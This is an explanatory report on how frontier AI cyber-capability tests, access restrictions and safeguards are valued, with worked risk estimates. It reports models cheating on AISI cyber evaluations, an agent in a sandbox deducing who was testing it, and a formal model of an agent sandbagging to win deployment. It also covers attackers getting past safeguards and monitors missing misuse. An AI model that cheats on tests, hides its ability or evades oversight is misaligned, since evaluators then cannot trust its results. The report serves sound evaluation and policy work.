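AISI tests models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

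The range is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. AISI points out that the network has no active defenders and that the range has no penalty for setting off alarms. The attack also starts inside the network, so the range doesn't measure the chance of getting in, which was the first link of the attack chain in the ransomware example. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the range as the best available public proxy for this kind of capability but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. A model could finish the range and still fail against a well-defended bank. Someone writing phishing emails could also find a model very useful even if it can't finish the range.

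Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. Three completions out of ten give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true completion rate. Two completions would have given an interval of about 3 to 56 per cent.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in its development) later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the older version's rate. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the older one had failed to complete it.

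The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Anthropic also rolled out the newer checkpoint to partners. AISI's first result therefore described a different, probably weaker model than the one people ended up using. Test results can also go out of date after deployment. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that after about five weeks, undocumented changes could be as large as the biggest difference they had seen from a deliberate update. They stress that the five-week figure is imprecise.

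### Number of trials and the pass mark

Suppose a dangerous model completes an attack in 10 per cent of attempts, and the evaluator flags any model that succeeds at least once. The test's sensitivity to this model is then 41 per cent with five attempts, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty.

Sensitivity also depends on the pass mark. Suppose each model gets ten attempts at the attack, and dangerous models succeed in 30 per cent of attempts while harmless ones succeed by luck in 2 per cent.

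| Flag the model if it succeeds | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | 97% | 18% |
| At least twice | 85% | 1.6% |
| At least three times | 62% | 0.1% |

The best row depends on the developer. Flagging a model after a single success makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be disastrous and a false alarm would cause only a two-week delay.

Running more attempts costs more, so evaluators can save money by concentrating attempts where their estimates are uncertain. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

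### Elicitation and compute

A test can only detect what the evaluators get the model to do. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. It includes giving the model suitable tools, letting it check its work, and making sure it isn't refusing tasks it could do, because a model that refuses to write malware gets the same score as one that can't.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with three simple techniques. They gave models larger budgets of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), replaced earlier material with a summary when a model's working memory filled up, and let models submit answers repeatedly, up to 999 times. Repeated submission improved performance on all the benchmarks where they examined it, while the benefit of the other two techniques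 varied. They regard their scores as lower bounds, since someone working hard on one particular task could probably get more out of the same model.

Cyber test results depend heavily on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 10 million, these models would never have completed it, however many times the evaluators ran it. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, models solved about 8 per cent only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably do work that takes a human expert about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do work that takes about four hours.

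Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a test that keeps the same token budget every year gradually becomes less sensitive. AISI uses a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens to track trends because it makes models comparable, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. A fixed budget is reasonable for measuring progress but would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

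Raising the token budget gets expensive. AISI found that each doubling adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds five points, for example, raising the measured success rate from 40 to 60 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens. At some point the extra sensitivity isn't worth the extra cost. AISI is trying to find that point by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. In some fields this happens early. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

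The right budget also depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that performance at high budgets is informative about well-resourced attackers, while performance at low budgets is informative about the rest. A score that takes 100 million tokens to reach may overstate what a petty fraudster will do with the model this year, though it will overstate this less as tokens get cheaper.

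### Mistakes in scoring

Evaluators can score a test wrongly even when it brings out the behaviour they are looking for. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set rules. A model that breaks the rules to get the string may look more capable than it is. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to stop cheating from inflating the published scores. Cheating is still useful evidence about the model's propensities.

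Looking only at the outcome can also hide harm. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the marginal risk framework, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake while booking it. An evaluator would have to look at every step to notice. His example appears in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

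Human graders introduce errors of their own. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent's raw scores levelled off even though the agent was improving. Expert panels that grade AI-assisted attack plans, as in Righetti's bioterrorism scenario, could have the same problem if their members change from one model to the next.

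### Models that recognise a test

The methods described so far assume that the model tries equally hard in a test and in real use. But a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, might behave better than usual when tested, or it might sandbag, which means hiding what it can do.

In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can find out a great deal about who is testing it, but not that it would change its behaviour as a result, which is harder to establish.

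There are theoretical reasons to expect that some would. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses an idealised agent with ability *η* that chooses how well to perform, *a*. Falling short of its ability costs the agent ½(*η* − *a*)² now, but a weaker performance makes future deployment more likely, and the agent values deployment at *B*. The agent holds back more when *B* is larger, when it cares more about the future (*δ*), when decision-makers rely more on the test (*ω*) and when deployment responds more strongly to performance (*ν*). In the simplest case, where the chance of deployment falls in a straight line as performance rises, the agent's best shortfall is

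$$\eta - a = \delta\,\omega\,\nu\,B$$

If nobody uses the results, *ω* is zero and the agent performs at full strength, but the test is also worth nothing. As a release depends more on a test, the value of an honest result grows, and so does the incentive to produce a dishonest one.

The result is relevant even if no current model reasons this way, because developers have a similar incentive. A company that wants to launch can choose a small token budget, run five attempts and truthfully report that it found nothing.

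In the worked example, suppose that half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught now recognise that they are being tested, and pass. Sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result rises from 5.3 to 14.3 per cent. Running more trials won't fix this, because a model that recognises the test once will probably do so again.

If the developer doesn't know that sensitivity has fallen, the test can do more harm than good. In the row of the table where restricting costs 10 per cent of the damage, a developer with no test would restrict. With the test, it releases every model that passes, believing that only 5.3 per cent of them are dangerous, and expects to gain 3.6 per cent of *D*. In fact 14.3 per cent are dangerous, so the developer loses 3.6 per cent of *D* compared with not testing, even if the test is free.

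### What would have happened without the test

To credit a test with changing a release, we have to guess what the developer would have done without it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Without testing, Anthropic would have had to extrapolate from earlier models. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend. A developer relying on the trend would probably have underestimated the model and done less to prepare defenders. This suggests the tests were valuable, though most of the credit may belong to Anthropic's own tests, since AISI published its findings only after Anthropic had announced the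 model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that sceptics have pointed to the two models' similar results on various cyber benchmarks. The launches still differed, so the scores alone evidently didn't determine how either company released its model. The companies may have trusted their safeguards to different degrees or disagreed about how much damage was likely. If OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.5 the same way regardless of its result on the range, that result was worth only what it contributed to other decisions, such as advice to defenders.

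The Astra delay in August 2026 is a clearer case of a test result changing a release, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI had already restricted Sol in June, so it might well have restricted Astra without alarming results. In that case, the test's value is only the difference between a restricted release and a delayed one.

The same test is worth less to a developer that is already worried. If the developer starts out 90 per cent sure that a model is dangerous, a negative result from the test in the worked example still leaves a 67 per cent chance of danger. Unless restricting access has very large downsides, the developer would restrict it whatever the result.

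These cases would be easier to judge if developers committed in advance to how they would act on test results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as cancelling a launch, redesigning the model or stepping up monitoring. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what the developer did. The drawback, as in the sandbagging model, is that once a trigger is published, everyone knows exactly which result to avoid.

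### Testing by governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main civilian testing body in the United States. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs*. It had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker guardrails, which helps evaluators elicit a model's capabilities without mistaking refusal for inability.

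CAISI's position has since weakened. The AP reported in November that the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, and critics worried that findings could be altered or muted. CAISSI still produces guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISSI helped write for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But its tests are worth less if officials tone down the results or if the results never reach users such as hospitals.

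A separate programme covers hacking. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Models that reach its threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they give such a model to trusted partners. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the programme's framework, but it hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

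Some secrecy is defensible, since a developer could train a model to score low on a published test. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating the test's sensitivity or false-positive rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money.

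The framework gives the government no power to block a release after a bad result. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stresses that participation is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The developer decides how to respond to a bad result, although the government can still apply pressure, as the restrictions on Sol showed.

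The value of information formula can account for uncertainty about whether the developer will act on the government's test result. In the row of the table where the loss from restricting is 40 per cent of the damage, the developer releases the model unless the result is positive, and the test is worth 6.4 per cent of *D*. If there is only an even chance that the developer acts on a positive result from the government, the test is worth half as much, or 3.2 per cent of *D*.

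A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make that response more certain. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying them. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. An unfinished review would have the same effect as a clean result, so an understaffed reviewer would miss more dangerous models no matter how good its methods were.

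## Estimating what an access restriction is worth

Unlike a test, an access restriction prevents harm directly, by keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Its value depends on how much misuse it stops, how long it makes a difference and what it costs everyone else:

$$V = (H_{\text{wide}} - H_{\text{restricted}}) \times t - C$$

Each *H* is the AI-enabled harm per year under one release condition, *t* is the number of years before attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, and *C* is the cost of the restriction, most of which falls on legitimate users.

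### The exposure factor

To estimate the harm that remains under a restriction, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the harm under a public API by an exposure factor:

$$s = \text{access} \times \text{capability} \times \text{throughput} \times \text{detection failure} + \text{leakage}$$

| Term | Meaning | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor access | The share of attackers who can get an account | How often identity checks accept impostors, forged documents and front companies |
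| Capability retained | How much of the model's dangerous ability they can use | How often attempts to get round the model's refusals succeed |
| Throughput | How heavily they can use it, compared with a public API | Usage limits and account logs |
| Detection failure | The share of harmful use that the provider fails to catch | How often monitors miss misuse that auditors plant |
| Leakage | Harmful use that bypasses all these controls | Rates of account theft and insider misuse, and the security of the model's weights |

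In an invented example, 5 per cent of ransomware gangs get through the vetting. The model helps them 90 per cent as much as it would under a public API, usage limits halve their volume, and monitoring misses 40 per cent of what they do. Their exposure factor is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.009, so the restriction stops more than 99 per cent of the harm. If leakage through stolen accounts adds another 1 per cent of the original harm, the factor more than doubles, to 0.019. Stricter vetting would not reduce this leakage, because the formula adds it after multiplying the other terms.

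The paper sets a separate factor for each attacker tier, since an identity check stops a casual scammer more easily than an intelligence agency with a convincing front company. Under trusted access, it assumes that 1 per cent of the lowest tier can get an account, compared with nearly all of the highest. The factors below are guesses, which the paper calls uncited priors and offers for auditors to check, not as measurements of any real programme.

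| Release condition | AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

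By these figures, moving from a public API to trusted access averts about $67.6 billion a year, but only $39.0 billion if the developer already filters dangerous requests.

### The calculation for a model like Claude Mythos Preview

The last column of the table is for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The paper divides the $500 billion cybercrime total into ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it gives guesses for how many extra attacks AI would cause, what share of those would succeed and how much damage each success would do. For example, it assumes that there are 80 million attempts a year to take over accounts by phishing and that AI would add 20 per cent, or 16 million. If 12 per cent of those extra attempts succeed and each does $10,000 of damage, the total is $19.2 billion.

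Adding up the attacks in each tier and applying the trusted-access factors gives the $0.32 billion total:

| Attacker tier | Attacks | Harm under a public API | Exposure factor | Harm under trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, off-the-shelf malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| AT2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
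| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| AT4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or software suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| AT5 | Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
| Total | | $67.9 billion | | $316 million |

Under a public API, 73 per cent of the harm comes from the two lowest tiers. Trusted access removes nearly all of that, leaving AT3 as the largest source, with about half of the remaining harm.

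The AT3 row assumes that 60 per cent of AI-enabled attacks on large firms succeed. This rate comes from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, although the paper's step-by-step estimate of the same quantity is about seven times lower. The other rows don't depend on the test, so by this method a model that never completed the range would still cause $49.9 billion of harm a year. If the people denied access to Mythos Preview can use an older public model of that kind instead, the restriction averts only about $18 billion a year.

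The calculation also counts only extra attacks. If AI raised the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, that would add another $16 billion a year.

The weakest assumptions for trusted access are the success rates in the top two tiers. The paper puts them at 1 per cent or less, well below the 10 to 20 per cent it assumes for attacks in these tiers without AI, on the grounds that AI would tempt unskilled newcomers to try very difficult attacks and most would fail. That makes sense for a public API, but under trusted access, vetting keeps most of the newcomers out, and the attackers who still get in are disproportionately competent.

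If we assume, as a check, that AI-enabled attacks in the top two tiers (AT4 and AT5) succeed as often as attacks in those tiers do without AI, harm under a public API rises by only 5 per cent, to $71.3 billion. Under trusted access, harm rises by 56 per cent, to $0.49 billion, and the top two tiers' share of it rises from less than 4 per cent to 38 per cent. The estimate for a restricted release can therefore depend heavily on an assumption that hardly affects the estimate for a public one.

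### How strict a restriction has to be

The calculation can also run backwards, from a level of harm that a developer or regulator would accept to the exposure that would produce it:

$$s_{\max} = \frac{H_{\text{acceptable}}}{H_{\text{public}}} = \frac{1}{67.9} \approx 1.5\%$$

Keeping AI-enabled harm below $1 billion a year requires cutting exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under a public API. A $500 million limit requires cutting it to 0.74 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the baseline cost of cybercrime. The $1 billion limit allows exposure of 7.4 per cent if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but only 0.74 per cent if cybercrime costs $1 trillion.

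The authors took the $1 billion figure from SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that counts a single incident causing that much damage as one type of catastrophe. They acknowledge that their own figure is an annual total, made up mostly of small crimes, so exceeding it would not mean a catastrophe had happened. A regulator worried mainly about catastrophes should pay more attention to AT4 and AT5, the tiers where the authors expect trusted access to work worst.

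If the paper's guesses are right, trusted access brings overall exposure down to 0.47 per cent, about a third of what the $1 billion limit allows. That margin is thin, because if another 1 per cent of the harm leaked past the controls in every tier, it would add $679 million and bring the total to almost exactly $1 billion. The total would also reach almost exactly $1 billion if the AT3 factor were 4.7 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. With cybercrime at $1 trillion and the higher success rates in AT4 and AT5, the total reaches $0.99 billion without any extra leakage.

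Safety filters alone fall far short of meeting the limit, since the authors assume they leave 58 per cent of the harm. Only an audit could establish whether a real trusted-access programme meets the limit.

### How long the benefit lasts

These annual figures assume the restriction keeps working all year. If somebody releases an equivalent model with open weights, attackers can download that one instead. Suppose the open model eliminates the restriction's benefit from the day it is released.

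| Equivalent open model arrives after | Harm averted in the first year |
|---|---|
| 4 months | $22.5 billion |
| 6 months | $33.8 billion |
| 12 months or more | $67.6 billion |

Four months would be fast by most estimates. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, but notes that they seem to have caught up in some areas already. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which is 8 to 14 months after that model's launch in April. Both estimates are rough, and Epoch's is about models in general, so the gap in hacking ability could be wider or narrower.

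Closed competitors catch up sooner. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to partners in June, less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, and reports that Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. Sol's arrival didn't immediately end the benefit of restricting Mythos Preview, because OpenAI restricted Sol at first too. The benefit lasts until the first company with an equivalent model releases it without effective safeguards, and the developer that restricted its model first can't control when that happens.

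An open model may not cancel the whole benefit at once, either. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers would gain first. If the top three tiers switched to the open model after four months but the bottom two couldn't use it until the following year, the restriction would avert $55.5 billion in the first year, more than twice the figure in the table. This is probably too optimistic, because a petty criminal who can't run a large model may be able to pay someone else to do it.

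### What defenders can do in the interval

A delay also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model to exploit them, and the fixes keep working after the restriction stops mattering. Suppose an open model arrives after four months, and defenders' work in those months makes AI-enabled harm over the rest of the year 10 per cent lower than it would have been after a wide release. At the open-weight rate of $135.8 billion a year, that adds about $9 billion to the value of the restriction.

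Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is some evidence of how much defenders can do with such a model. Anthropic launched the project in early April, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

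Checking and patching flaws is now harder than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

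That is only 14 per cent, but Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and it may have missed some patches that maintainers didn't announce. Maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Users then often take a long time to install each patch.

A longer delay is worth much more if defenders have enough people to make the repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which could help them draft patches but doesn't directly provide people to review them. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's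 *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,300 per potential issue, which is low compared with the cost of the engineers' time needed to deal with the results.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of harm prevented. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or what share were fixed. And fixing a flaw prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

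### How restricted releases have worked

Anthropic chose Glasswing partners, including Cloudflare and Cisco, whose software many people depend on. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The new group included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

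A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the general public, and kept Mythos 5 for approved partners. On 12 June, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone. Parts of the NSA, which had gained access through Glasswing, also lost Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

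Access has widened considerably since then. In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. In October, it opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can now apply for Mythos models from an ordinary paid account, according to the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). At the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service.

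OpenAI took a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in May the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use it to look for bugs and study malware but not to write malware or steal credentials. In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, while Daybreak Red also allows offensive tasks.

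OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September but restricted some of its cyber capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, a small group of Daybreak Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Its API accepts requests only from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. This makes a stolen password less useful. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. An impostor who gets into the programme therefore obtains a better hacking tool than the public has, so the capability term in the exposure factor can exceed 1.

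Exposure also grows as a programme expands. If one in every thousand approved users is an impostor, a programme with 200 partners would probably have none, and one with 200,000 users would have about 200. Staff can vet a few dozen large companies individually, but not everyone who applies from a personal account.

To estimate the exposure factor of these programmes, one would want data on how often they admit impostors and how often users lose control of their accounts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that such data may not exist publicly for every type of release. Rumours are no substitute for it. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had described Mythos breaking into classified systems, which prompted widespread speculation. According to GovCon Wire, a US official later explained that this was an authorised test of the agency's own networks.

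### What restriction costs legitimate users

Most people affected by a restriction don't intend to attack anyone. Security work suffers most, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic acknowledges that its publicly available models block most cyber work. When Fable refuses such a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers.

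Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, and if users made similar requests of both models, more than half of the earlier blocks could have been avoided without weakening protection.

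Vetting can be quick for those who pass. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Claude's safeguards in the morning and had approval by the afternoon, but one success doesn't show how long applicants usually wait or how many legitimate ones fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos customers must also, by default, let the company keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some eligible customers can keep an existing exemption, but the rule could still put off a firm that has promised its clients not to store their data elsewhere.

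Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. An approved security firm can offer its clients something that an equally skilled but unapproved competitor can't. Small organisations may also struggle to pay for access. OpenAI is addressing this with a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

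Denying defenders access to a model does more harm as attackers catch up. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for getting advanced models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers deploy AI at scale. Once an open model matches the restricted one, keeping defenders from using the restricted model prevents little harm but still slows their work.

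The $67.9 billion estimate includes none of these losses because it is based on the assumption that AI gives defenders no help. The paper tests that assumption by letting defensive AI offset part of the harm from AT1 and AT2. A 25 per cent offset reduces harm under a public API to $55.5 billion, and a 75 per cent offset reduces it to $30.7 billion. Even with the larger offset, trusted access would avert about $30 billion a year if everything else in the model were right.

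But these offsets leave out what defenders could do with AI against the $500 billion of cybercrime that happens without it. If a wide release prevented an extra 13.5 per cent of this cybercrime compared with a restricted one, it would prevent as much harm as the restriction does. If people without access would use older models instead, so that the restriction averts only $18 billion of harm, an extra 3.6 per cent would be enough. Nobody has measured this difference, but it may be small, because Glasswing's partners maintain much of the software that everyone else uses and their patches also protect people without access.

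The number of defenders left out is easier to estimate. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose a restriction excludes 300,000 of them for four months and averts $22.5 billion of harm in that time. The restriction is worthwhile if excluding them costs less than $75,000 each on average, including losses to people who rely on their software. If it averts harm at the lower rate of $18 billion a year, the limit is about $20,000. An ordinary small business is unlikely to lose that much by waiting four months, but the maintainer of a software library that millions of people use could easily cause larger losses by missing one serious flaw.

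## Estimating what safeguards and monitoring add

Restricting access to a model keeps out most attackers but not all, and a public release lets everyone in. What attackers can do once they have access depends on the model's safeguards and on how closely the provider monitors its use. The exposure factor represents safeguards with a term for capability retained and monitoring with a term for detection failure. The published values for both terms are guesses.

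Developers measure their safeguards by paying red-teamers to attack them and recording how long a successful attack takes or how often attacks succeed. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) explains that developers can base decisions on these measurements only if they know what level of risk each one corresponds to. For example, a developer who knows that an expert needed seven hours to get past a filter still doesn't know whether a would-be terrorist would give up before succeeding.

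*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what safeguards add. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

### Turning effort into risk

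The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The calculation needs three curves:

- The safeguard evasion cost curve relates the number of harmful requests someone gets the AI to fulfil to the time they spend getting past its safeguards. Red-teaming provides this curve.
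- The time-cost curve relates an attempt's chance of success to the total time the attacker spends on it. Experts estimate one version for a world without the AI and another for the AI without safeguards, using the results of capability tests.
- The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long would-be attackers will keep trying before they give up. This also comes from experts.

If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the expected harm is

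$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

where *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t* and *f_T(t)* is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The uplift from the AI is *R* with the AI minus *R* without it. (For the case without AI, the paper prints the formula with the unprotected AI's curve. This looks like a slip, because it would make the uplift negative.)

Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success:

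$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day. Without safeguards, 90 requests take 30 days. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 30 days with an unprotected model.

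The following example uses invented numbers. Each year 100 novices make an attempt, and the safeguards cost each of them two months.

| Time they will spend | Novices | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Three months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| One year | 10 | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

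The bottom row is the number of novices in each group times their chance of success, added across the groups. Without AI, for example, the total is 30 × 0.1% + 10 × 1% = 0.13.

Novices who will spend only a month give up before they get past the safeguards. Those who will spend three months have one month left to use the model, which gives them no better chance than they would have without AI. Those who will spend a year still have ten months left, so they lose very little.

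The safeguards cut the model's uplift by about half, from 0.73 to 0.35 additional expected successes a year. All of the remaining uplift comes from the ten most persistent novices.

Stronger safeguards would have diminishing returns. Suppose they delay each novice by four months instead of two, and that eight months with an unprotected model gives a 3.5 per cent chance of success. The remaining uplift falls from 0.35 to 0.25 successes a year. The first two months of delay prevent 0.38 successes a year, but the next two prevent only 0.10. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the first improvement is worth $380 million a year before costs and the second $100 million.

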